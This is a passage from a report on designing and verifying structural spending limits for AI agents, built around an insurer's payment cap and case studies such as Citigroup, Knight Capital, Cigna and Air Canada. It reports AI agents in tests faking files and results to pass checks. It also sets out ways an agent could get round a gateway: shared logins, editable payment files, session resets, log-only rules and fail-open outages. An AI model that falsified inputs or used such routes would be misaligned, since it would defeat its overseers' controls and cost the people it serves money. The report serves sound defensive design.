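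Some facts have no reliable source of this kind, so software may rely on a model to supply them. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which fixed rules decide whether an agent's tool call may go ahead. A language model supplies some of the facts, such as whether part of the request came from an untrusted document. The model has to choose from a fixed list of answers, but it can still choose the wrong one, and the rules will then be applied correctly to false information.

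### Loan officers who tried again

The best evidence on false figures comes from research on people. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank's software gave each applicant a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically rejected anyone whose rating was worse than a cut-off. Loan officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the information they had entered and ask for a new rating.

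The loan officers also had a reason to do so, because a bonus of up to 25% of their salary depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. Getting a loan approved was worth about 20 times as much to an officer as improving an approved applicant's rating by one step.

In one case, an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000. The rating was 12, one step short of the cut-off of 11. In the application, the officer raised the customer's monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950 and reduced the debts to €10,000, and it passed. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, which made it fail, and changed them back to €10,000, and the bank granted the loan.

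Across the bank, officers requested more ratings for applicants who had just missed the cut-off. In 2009 and 2010, applications first rated 11, the worst passing rating, went through the software 1.93 times on average, compared with 2.76 times for those first rated 12. Until the end of 2008, the cut-off was 14, and the jump was between 14 (2.09 times) and 15 (3.23 times). The jump moved with the cut-off, so the cut-off very probably caused it.

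The repayment records suggest that officers were doing more than correcting mistakes. Among loans with a final rating of 11 under the later cut-off, 10.11% defaulted within a year if the officer had requested more than two ratings, compared with 7.83% if the officer had requested one or two. Under the earlier cut-off, the figures for loans rated 14 were 12.15% and 7.09%. The difference was not significant further from the cut-off. The first rating also predicted default better than the improvement that followed, which would be unexpected if the new information were more accurate.

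The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

The cut-off was structural for the loan officers by the test in the first section, because the software refused every application below it. But the officers controlled the figures that produced the rating, and the bank checked the supporting documents only for a random sample of loans. Officers had to document an increase in income, but they could reduce a customer's recorded debts just by leaving some out. Berg and colleagues found that reductions in recorded debts and costs predicted default.

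The bank's official records contained only the last rating for each application. The researchers could do the study because one little-used risk management system had kept every rating. An organisation with a similar cut-off should keep a record of every attempt, and it could send an application to a second person whenever new figures turn a rejection into an approval.

### Purchases just below a threshold

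Studies of government purchasing have found that when purchases above some value require a more demanding procedure, an unusual number come in just below that value. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) examined a reform that let public bodies choose in advance which firms could compete for contracts below certain new thresholds. Purchases of construction work and services clustered just below those thresholds, and purchases of goods did so to a lesser degree. Because the thresholds were new, the clusters are hard to explain as a coincidence of ordinary prices.

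Splitting happened in Colombia, but it explained little of the cluster of small purchases just below a cut-off. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) examined small purchases that fell within 5% below a cut-off and looked for related purchases, which the same public body made in the same product group within 45 days. Purchases near the cut-off were no more likely to have a related purchase than small purchases far below it. They were slightly more likely to have one from the same supplier, by 0.6 percentage points on a base of 2.0%.

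Officials may also have understated the value of a contract and raised it later. Colombian law allows additions of up to 50% of the original value. Among contracts that officials had apparently kept just below the threshold for a tender, 48.9% later received an addition, compared with 44.1% of contracts just above it. That 4.8-point difference could be chance (standard error 3.1). The 9.8-point difference from unmanipulated contracts of the same value (standard error 3.2) is much harder to attribute to chance. The contracts just below the threshold also reached the 50% maximum more often than those just above it (16.2% against 10.9%).

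An insurance claim can grow in the same way, for example if a builder finds damp a month after the agent has paid for a new ceiling. A cap per claim should therefore have no time limit.

### Do AI agents do the same?

There appears to be no comparable study of thousands of real decisions by AI agents near an approval limit. The closest evidence comes from small simulations.

In the test with a $1,200 refund request, Stettler and colleagues also had software refuse any single refund above $500. No larger refund went through, but in nine of the 60 runs the agent paid an unrequested $500. An insurer that saw many payments of exactly the maximum would have reason to investigate. The test doesn't show that the agents were trying to evade the limit, though, and the researchers report no run in which an agent split the $1,200 into smaller refunds.

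There is better evidence that agents will falsify the information a check relies on. When Li and colleagues gave agents performance targets, some created dummy files to get past validation checks, and some made up the statistical results they needed after an experiment failed. This resembles what the loan officers did with customers' debts, although the tasks were designed to elicit misbehavior.

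An agent could be more or less prone to this behaviour than a person. It earns no bonus, but a target in its instructions may have a similar effect. It can also easily request a new rating hundreds of times in an hour, while a loan officer has a customer waiting. A limit on the number of attempts would therefore matter more for an agent than it did for the bank's staff.

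## What happens above the limit: warnings, overrides and human approval

A storm damages a customer's roof, and the roofer's invoice is $6,000. The claims agent requests payment, and the payment software compares the amount with the $2,500 limit. The software can respond to this over-limit request in three ways.

| Response | What happens to the $6,000 request | Who can still get it paid |
|---|---|---|
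| Refuse it (a hard block) | The software rejects it and returns an error | Someone with a higher limit, who has to make a new request |
| Warn (a soft block) | The software returns a warning, then pays if the agent confirms | The agent |
| Hold it | The software stores the request and pays only if a supervisor approves | The supervisor |

A limit is still advisory if software warns the agent but lets it proceed. If the payment tool returns the message "amount exceeds limit, resend with confirm set to true", the agent can resend the request with that setting. It may then include the confirmation with the next large claim before any warning appears. In tests by Tian and colleagues, small models often seemed to copy their last decision on a similar case.

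A refusal and a hold both bind the agent, since nothing it sends will release the money. The hold is usually more convenient. The roof does need repairing, and with a hold a supervisor can approve the stored request without anyone re-entering the details.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

One of the best-documented failures of a soft block involved a human trader's typing mistake at Citigroup in London. The case is useful here because two British regulators recorded which blocks the trader could override, which ones held, and how much each stopped.

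A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for their total value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created an order for $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

The trader checked the size of the order in a field that normally displayed its value, but the price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

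A window then appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. It had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". Without reading the whole list, the trader clicked the first, which overrode all the soft blocks at once. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the regulator responsible for the soundness of banks, reports that 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks and criticizes how easily traders could click through the window.

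The hard blocks applied to each stock separately and rejected any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They stopped $248 billion of orders. The $100 million limit on the order's total value was only a soft block. Its warning was at the bottom of the list and didn't show the total, because the market data was missing. A second window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

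The next system rejected another $7 billion of orders, bringing the total stopped by controls to $255 billion. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm that was due to sell the shares gradually over the day. As it sold, further controls suspended 242 of the 284 remaining orders. These were holds that another desk could release, but the team covering for that desk did not escalate the alerts. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

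No hard block in London covered the order's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled the whole order. The bank added it there on 13 May, eleven days after the incident.

An AI agent would not have to scroll, because it receives the full text of a warning. But it could still make the trader's other mistake of taking a wrong figure as confirmation because it matched expectations. An agent that has misread an invoice as $6,000 may well confirm a payment of $6,000 when a warning repeats that amount.

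A hard block can prevent a disaster even when it is set far above the size of ordinary business. A $4 billion block is almost 70 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell. But if the trader had typed one extra zero, the $580 million order would have triggered only a soft warning. An organisation can therefore use different responses at different amounts. The insurer might hold any request above $2,500 for a supervisor and refuse any request above $50,000, even with a supervisor's approval.

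### Approving the $6,000 roof

A hold is only as strong as the approval that releases it. If the payment tool has a field called "approved by" and the agent can fill it in, the limit is advisory again. For the roof, a structural approval could work like this:

1. The agent asks to pay $6,000 to the roofer's bank account for claim 208. The payment software stores the request under its own number and pays nothing.
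2. A supervisor opens an approval screen that the agent's login cannot reach. It shows the amount, the account and the documents for the claim.
3. The supervisor approves. The software records the supervisor's name, the request number, the claim, the amount, the account and an expiry time 48 hours away.
4. The software compares the stored request with the approval. If every detail matches and the approval is unexpired and unused, it marks the approval as used and pays.

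The agent must have no way to issue the approval, even indirectly. If supervisors approve payments by clicking a link in an email, an agent that can read their inbox can click the link. The software should also check the supervisor's own limit, because a supervisor who may approve up to $5,000 should not be able to release $6,000.

The approval names the exact amount and payee so that nobody has to interpret it. Comparing two account numbers leaves no room for a model to wrongly infer consent, as happened in a test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company tested its reviewing model on 52 real actions in which its programming agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, in some cases after the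 user had approved a similar action.

For the same reason, a changed request needs a new approval. Suppose the roofer finds rotten timber and raises the invoice to $6,400. The extra $400 is well within the agent's limit, but the supervisor approved $6,000, so the software holds the new request. A changed bank account matters even more, because a fraudster who has seen the roofer's invoice might email the insurer "new payment details" just after the supervisor has approved the payment.

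The expiry time protects against changes that do not appear in the request. The customer might withdraw the claim, or a colleague might discover that the policy had lapsed before the storm, but an approval from three months ago would still match the amount and the account. Allowing each approval to be used only once prevents a repeated request from paying the roofer twice.

The supervisor's screen should show the figures from the stored request. If it showed only the agent's summary, and the agent had wrongly written "roof repair, $600", the supervisor would approve $600 but the software would pay the amount in the stored request.

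If nobody answers, the money should stay where it is. The software can alert a second supervisor after a day so that the customer doesn't wait indefinitely, but it should never treat silence as approval. (Administrators may also have an emergency way to release a payment, which brings risks of its own.)

Once the roofer is paid, the claim totals $6,000. Because the cap is $2,500 per claim, the agent is not authorized to approve any more payments on it, and even a $90 bill for a tarpaulin should go to the supervisor. If the software left approved payments out of the running total, the agent could add another $2,500 to a claim that already needed a supervisor.

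### 1.2 seconds a claim

These controls guarantee that a person with the right login clicked "approve". They cannot guarantee that the person judged the claim.

In 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that the health insurer Cigna used software to check whether the diagnosis on a bill was one Cigna accepted for the procedure. When it was not, Cigna's doctors signed off on the denial. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 25,000 hours instead of about 100.

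Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as the tests and treatments themselves. When a proper review costs as much as the claim, an insurer has a financial reason to have the doctor sign the denial without reviewing the claim.

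Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate and said the process used simple matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", covered about 50 low-cost procedures, and led to denials of less than 1% of its claims. In a fuller reply, Cigna added that it automatically paid 94% of the claims that went through the process, and that medical directors reviewed those where the codes did not match. Former employees had told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patient records. Cigna's percentages don't measure how long a doctor spent on each claim.

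The dispute continued in court with a lawsuit in July 2023, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that Cigna members asked a federal court in California on 30 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people.

Claude Code has traditionally asked programmers for permission before running commands, unless they choose another setting. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study, without revealing what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about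 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

The testers had less at stake than a claims supervisor would, since they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic reviewer as a replacement for these requests. That reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. People blocked only six commands that it had allowed, so adding human approval to the automatic check would have made almost no difference in this test.

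Professional experience does not necessarily stop people from following discriminatory AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

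Discrimination may be especially hard to notice, because each decision can look reasonable and the pattern appears only across many cases. An invoice that doesn't add up should be easier to spot. But the claims agent could also discriminate, for example by offering slightly less to customers who write poor English, and a supervisor who sees one claim at a time would probably miss it.

### Sending the supervisor fewer requests

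*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs testing. It lists workload and badly placed approval steps among the things that can weaken a review.

The most direct remedy for rubber-stamping is to ask for fewer approvals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving every decision "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". It recommends individual approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, and looser supervision for the rest.

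An insurer can also combine requests. After the $9,000 kitchen fire, a supervisor could receive one request listing all four tradesmen, with the amount and account for each. The supervisor then sees the size of the whole claim, and the approval is as exact as it would be with four separate requests.

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. People may think harder about one substantial proposal than about the fortieth small one. They may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command. Too many requests can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used the setting that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

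The insurer needs evidence before it exempts a type of claim from review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, suggests auditing roughly 3/q cases and requiring that none contain errors, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. If the insurer can tolerate one wrong payment in 200, q is 0.005 and it needs about 600 audits with no errors.

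### Evidence from outside the file

A supervisor who looks only at the invoice that misled the agent can easily make the same mistake. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) gave three people with experience of reviewing loans a package of forged documents each. They raised a concern supported by the evidence in only 10.6% of 132 judgements. Three reviewers are far too few to generalise to the profession, and the forgeries changed identity details, not amounts, but the result is consistent with the worry that a good forgery contains little for a reviewer to find.

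For the roof, outside evidence might come from calling the roofer on a number that isn't from the invoice, or from a weather record for the night of the storm. The supervisor could also compare the bank account with the one the insurer used for the same roofer last year. These checks take minutes, which is another reason to send supervisors fewer claims.

Reviewers also have to look at the evidence. *Counting the Bandages* describes a test in which reviewers checked AI-drafted briefs, some of which contained a wrong figure. When the reviewers were told the true error rate, 30%, they looked something up in every review. When they were told it was 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. Whenever they looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, they corrected it. The test did not involve insurance claims, but the result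 is a reason to keep reassuring statistics off the approval screen. A label such as "agent 97% confident" might well discourage a supervisor from opening the invoice.

The agent's argument for paying can have a similar effect. Anthropic's reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. Including the explanations and tool results made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went too far. People may respond differently from a model, but an insurer could easily show the supervisor the documents before the agent's recommendation.

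AI assistance can improve review if it directs people to particular facts. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people checking debt-collection cases, in which a court may rule against a debtor who has not responded. The assistant organised each case by legal requirement, such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. Accuracy rose by 6.0% and the time per requirement fell by more than 25%. Reviewers also made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt.

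The claims supervisor should probably answer a few narrow questions instead of clicking a single "approve" button. Does the invoice total match the amount requested? Does the account belong to the roofer? Was the policy in force on the night of the storm? The supervisor can look up each answer, and a wrong answer is easier to trace later than a mistaken general approval.

### Planted mistakes and a limit on approvals

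An insurer can test whether its supervisors notice mistakes by adding a fictitious claim to the queue, such as one with a $6,000 invoice whose items add up to $4,600, and recording whether the supervisor catches the difference. Approving the fictitious claim must not release any money. In Anthropic's study, only the text of the request changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

If supervisors catch 30 of 50 planted mistakes, the insurer has a rough detection rate of 60%, where before it had only a list of approvals. *Counting the Bandages* cautions that planted errors can overstate detection, perhaps because they are more obvious than real ones. The insurer should therefore vary them and base some on mistakes that supervisors have missed in the past. It seems fair to tell staff that the queue contains tests, but not which claims are tests. Knowing this may make supervisors more attentive.

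The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is the best argument here for limiting how many approvals one person handles. It doesn't show what the limit should be, or whether a break would restore attention. An insurer could base a first limit on how long a proper review takes. If each claim needs ten minutes and a supervisor has six hours a day for reviews, the supervisor can review 36 claims a day. If the agent refers 60, the insurer needs a second supervisor or fewer referrals.

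The approval software can enforce a daily limit of 36 approvals by refusing a supervisor's thirty-seventh. It can also remove any button for approving several claims at once. According to Knight, reviewers at large health plans look closely at the most complex cases and approve the rest as a batch, so the records of those approvals contain only a name and a timestamp.

A minimum review time is a weaker control than a daily cap on approvals. If the "approve" button stays grey for two minutes, a supervisor can't approve a claim in 1.2 seconds, but can wait without opening the file. The insurer would learn more by recording which documents the supervisor opened, though it still couldn't tell whether the supervisor read them. A daily cap leaves the claims that nobody has time to judge in a queue, where managers can see them.

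## How structural limits fail: other routes, changed settings and outages

Suppose the insurer's gateway correctly refuses every payment above $2,500, and supervisors carefully review the larger ones. The insurer can still lose far more than $2,500 on a claim if the money is paid by a route that bypasses the gateway.

### Ways round the gateway

The claims agent pays through one tool, and the gateway checks that tool. The insurer's older software may offer other ways to pay. For example, a tool for returning overpaid premiums can also send money to a customer's bank account. Default denial blocks the agent from using this tool at first, but the billing department may later allow it without thinking about claims.

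An agent can also get around its limit through a shared login or a payment file. If a developer gives the agent the same login as the overnight payment program, the payment system can't tell them apart and applies the program's higher limit to both. If the insurer writes the day's payments to a file that the bank collects each evening, an agent that can edit the file can add a payment without calling any payment tool.

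Closing these routes requires changes to the payment system as well as the gateway. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime targets* makes the same point about a related arrangement, in which the gateway stands in front of the agent itself. The gateway is useful there only if nobody can bypass it, so the administrator has to configure the receiving system to accept requests only from the gateway. The insurer's payment system should likewise reject any request from the agent that doesn't come through the gateway.

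An agent can exceed a spending limit if the running total covers only one session. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says rules in the Dogwood language can keep a total under a budget, based on what happened earlier in the same session. The gateway doesn't create the session's identifier; AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* tells developers to generate it and send it with each request. If the agent's code starts a new session for every claim, the total restarts from zero each time, so a daily cap needs a total that the payment system keeps itself.

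### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a fault that arose after its checks had run. This account follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight Capital neither admitted nor denied the findings.

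The firm's router took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once activated it. The old function originally counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Programmers had moved the count elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the function.

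When 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending orders to the market, with no count to stop it. Knight Capital made 4 million trades and was left with about $3.5 billion in unintended share purchases and $3.15 billion in unintended sales.

Most of the firm's checks against mistaken orders came before the router. The 212 orders were genuine, so they passed those checks. The insurer would have the same problem if its gateway approved a $900 payment and the payment software behind it then paid the $900 again and again.

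The trades accumulated in the "33 Account", which held, among other things, trades that the firm's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight Capital had not linked it to any automated control on the firm's overall exposure. Linking it would not have been enough, because the firm had no automated control that blocked orders once its total exposure passed a set amount.

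The $2 million limit was therefore advisory, and it worked poorly because staff relied on a monitoring screen that showed positions only after the trades, didn't display the limits and gave no automatic alerts. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell why because the account collected positions from several sources. The firm's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because the firm had not designed them as alerts.

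Knight Capital had reviewed its controls the year before, but it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

### Coverage as an assumption

Vendors of products that check an agent's tool calls usually promise to check every call, which is easy to mistake for a promise to check every action. If the agent can write and run a script, the script can contact the bank without making a tool call. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls complete mediation, the checking of every action, "an assumption about the deployment rather than a property of the mechanism" in such products. In several incidents in 2026, misconfigured test environments let AI agents reach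 real systems that their operators had meant to keep off limits.

KAIROS runs the agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with only a few connections to the outside. Tool calls and scripts the agent writes itself can only reach the outside through those connections, where a monitor can stop them. The monitor releases an action if its policy clearly permits it and refuses it if a rule forbids it. Otherwise, it generally holds the action while the agent carries on, and a second model rules on the action before it becomes irreversible. The second model cannot override the monitor's refusals.

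On the AgentDojo tests, KAIROS reduced the success rate of attacks on an agent built on GPT-4.1 from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks, about as many as without protection (82.7%). When the monitor instead refused every action the policy couldn't settle, task completion fell to 42.7%. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so the researchers connected KAIROS to the tool calls through an adapter. The results are evidence that KAIROS makes good decisions about the actions it receives, but they don't test whether an agent could escape the virtual machine.

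However, a monitor at the boundary works with files and network requests rather than named tools, so its policy can express only some of the rules that a tool-level check can. Hempel and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary. An insurer could keep the $2,500 rule in its gateway and use a firewall to stop the agent's machine from reaching any payment system except through that gateway.

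### Commitments that move no money

A bank's agent can raise a customer's credit line from $5,000 to $20,000 without paying anyone. The customer can then borrow the extra $15,000 over the following months, in purchases that each pass the bank's checks. Waiving an $8,000 debt only changes a record, but it costs the bank up to $8,000. If a claims agent writes to a neighbour that the policyholder's burst pipe damaged the flat below, that admission may decide who pays for the damage.

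The organisation can control credit line changes and debt write-offs the way it controls payments, because each needs a tool that can enforce a limit on the amount. Admissions and promises are harder to control because the agent can make them in an ordinary message.

The best-known example is the Air Canada case. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied within the 90 days, and could not get a refund.

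In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

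The ruling is a weak precedent. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and Air Canada didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations, Hedley (2024) called the ruling low-level and its analysis superficial. Still, an insurer would be unwise to expect a court to accept the argument that failed there.

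The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and lost money. The tribunal did not consider whether the chatbot had authority to grant a discount, so the case doesn't establish when an AI agent's promise is itself binding.

For human representatives, common-law countries answer that question partly through apparent authority. If a firm's own conduct led the customer reasonably to believe that its representative had permission to make an agreement, the firm must generally honour it, even if a secret internal limit forbade it. Courts may not apply this doctrine to software, because it developed around people. They may instead treat the agent's message as coming from the firm itself, which is unlikely to help the firm.

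The legal basis affects how much the insurer owes. Suppose the claims agent promises to pay for $9,000 of repairs that the policy doesn't cover, and the customer then orders $3,000 of work that they would otherwise have put off. If the promise binds the insurer, the customer could claim the $9,000. Damages for negligent misrepresentation are usually meant to put the customer back where they would have been without the false statement, so that claim would be closer to $3,000.

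Apparent authority requires the customer's belief to come from something the insurer did, so the agent's own statement that it can approve $9,000 may not be enough. But an insurer that puts the agent on its website and lets it settle claims every day has given customers some reason to believe it.

The insurer can weaken that belief by stating in the chat that any offer above $2,500 needs written confirmation from a supervisor. The notice has to be prominent, because the link did little to help Air Canada. The insurer can also require the agent to make offers through a tool that checks the amount and inserts standard text into the conversation. Software can hold any other message that contains a sum above $2,500. The software would still miss "Don't worry, we'll cover the whole roof", which commits the insurer to $6,000 without mentioning a number.

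### Limits that someone has changed

After a hailstorm, the insurer might raise the agent's limit to $5,000 for two weeks to deal with the backlog. If nobody lowers it again, the limit remains structural, but at twice the amount the insurer intended. Ordinary work doesn't reveal the mistake, because payments that should have gone to a supervisor now go through without an error message.

The simplest protection is to give every increase an end date that the software enforces. AWS's overview of its policy service lists date and time comparisons as unsupported, so a scheduled job would have to restore the old limit, and the higher limit would stay in force if that job failed. Having both a permit rule and a forbid rule helps because the insurer has to change both to allow $5,000, but restoring either one brings the limit back to $2,500.

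An agent must not be able to make such changes. AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* recommends separate roles for running the gateway and administering it. Administrators have one permission to edit rules and another to update the gateway. The agent should have neither, because anyone who can update the gateway can switch it from enforcing the rules to only logging its decisions. A claims agent needs neither permission. A programming agent that helps maintain the insurer's software might well have both for good reasons, and so could remove a limit that the claims agent can't change.

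Emergency overrides are easy to leave open. Suppose the gateway breaks on a Friday evening, and an administrator lets the payment system accept direct requests so that a family can get money for a hotel. On Monday the gateway is working and the agent is using it as usual, but the direct route is still open because everyone has forgotten it. An override should close by itself after an hour or two, allow only the payments someone has named, and notify a second person when it opens.

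Hurried changes can also make a failure worse. While Knight Capital's router was flooding the market with orders, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running the old function too. The SEC criticised the firm for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. For a payment agent, the safest emergency change is usually to stop its payments, and staff should know in advance who can do that.

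### Rules that only write to a log

Many systems can evaluate a rule without enforcing it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two such settings, one for the whole policy engine and one for each rule. If the engine is in log-only mode, it still determines which requests to deny, but the gateway doesn't enforce its decisions. If a single rule is in log-only mode, the engine leaves it out of the decision and still enforces the rest.

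The effect depends on the rule. In the earlier example, a forbid rule limits the claims agent to $2,500, although its whole department may pay up to $10,000.

| Setting | $900 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules enforced | Paid | Refused | Refused |
| The forbid rule only logs | Paid | Paid | Refused |
| The whole engine only logs | Paid | Paid | Paid |

The $900 column is the reason an insurer may not notice. Ordinary payments go through under all three settings.

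Whether the gateway enforces rules or only logs by default depends on how the insurer sets it up. AWS's developer guide gives enforcement as the engine's default, but an experimental AWS code library for creating gateways gives log-only. An insurer should therefore set the mode explicitly. A rule with the status "ACTIVE" may still only log, as in an example from the developer guide, because status and enforcement mode are separate fields.

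Log-only mode is useful for testing a change. Before lowering the agent's limit to $1,500, the insurer could add the new limit as a log-only forbid rule and count how many payments it would have refused. A count of zero could be wrong, though, because AWS warns that a missing permission can make the engine fail silently in log-only mode. The fault then appears only when someone turns on enforcement.

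### When the check is down

If the gateway requests a decision from the policy engine and gets no answer, it has to either refuse the payment or let it through. Engineers call the first failing closed and the second failing open. A limit that fails open is structural only while every part of it is working.

AWS's gateway fails closed in at least two documented cases. It denies every tool call if it lacks permission to consult the engine, and AWS states that the engine denies the affected requests if it can't reach the key that decrypts its rules. Not all AWS authorization products do the same. AWS's *Encrypting Resources in Amazon Verified Permissions* warns that decisions from that product "may be stale or inaccurate" when the key is out of reach, so it could still apply an outdated limit.

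Failing closed also has a cost. Suppose the gateway is down for four hours, during which the claims agent would have made 40 valid payments. If staff make them by hand at $40 each, the outage costs $1,600.

Now suppose the payments go through unchecked. Two of the agent's requests in those four hours are over the limit, at $6,000 each, and a supervisor would have rejected one such request in ten. The expected loss is

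2 × 0.1 × $6,000 = $1,200.

On these invented figures, failing open is $400 cheaper. But the calculation includes only ordinary mistakes. With no limit in force, an agent that confuses cents with dollars could pay $250,000 for a $2,500 repair. If the insurer can't recover such a payment, failing open is cheaper only when the chance of one during an outage is below

$400 / $250,000 = 0.16%,

or about one outage in 625. I doubt that any insurer could be confident of that. Outages are also not random moments. The faulty update that stopped the gateway may have damaged the agent too, and a fraudster who learns that the check fails open has a reason to wait for an outage or cause one.

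For most payments, the insurer should fail closed. The exception is a customer who can't wait, such as a family with nowhere to sleep after a fire. For these cases, the insurer can keep a separate emergency account that holds $10,000 and doesn't depend on the gateway. Staff, or even the agent, can pay hotel bills from it during an outage. The insurer can lose at most $10,000, as long as nothing refills the account automatically.

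A payment that fails during an outage must also not turn into a denied claim. In AWS's example of a refusal, the agent receives "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)", which doesn't mention an amount or a limit. An agent could easily misread this and tell the customer that their insurance policy doesn't cover the loss. The payment software should queue the request, and the agent should tell the customer only that the payment is delayed.

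## How to verify a structural limit

Verifying the limit means proving that no over-limit payment can occur, whatever the claims agent requests. A year of records with no over-limit payments is weak evidence, because the check goes untested if the agent never requests too much. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a public company's financial controls, similarly requires auditors to test a control directly rather than infer that it works from an absence of errors.

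The test therefore consists of sending bad requests, which doesn't require an AI model. A short script can log in as the agent and request $10,000, or minus $3,000, as often as the tester likes. This is a stronger test than watching a well-behaved agent. The payment system receives the same request from the same login whether a script or a model wrote it, so if it refuses the script, it will refuse the same request from the agent.

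The script must also make some requests that should succeed, since a crashed payment system would also fail to make a $10,000 payment. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) makes a similar point about mathematical proofs. A monitor that denies every call trivially meets the paper's definition of security, so someone has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

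AWS's guide to its refund rule includes a test script of this kind. The script sends a $450 refund, which the gateway should allow, and a $750 refund, which it should deny. But the script writes the tool's name with two underscores where the guide requires three, so the $750 refund would probably fail whatever the limit was, and only the $450 refund would reveal the mistake. A helper function in the same guide counts any response marked as an error as a denial, so a refund that failed because of an unknown order number would look like proof that the limit works.

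To be sure that the limit caused a refusal, the tester can set up two test claims that differ only in amount. If $2,400 goes through and $2,600 does not, the amount must be the reason.

### List every way to move money

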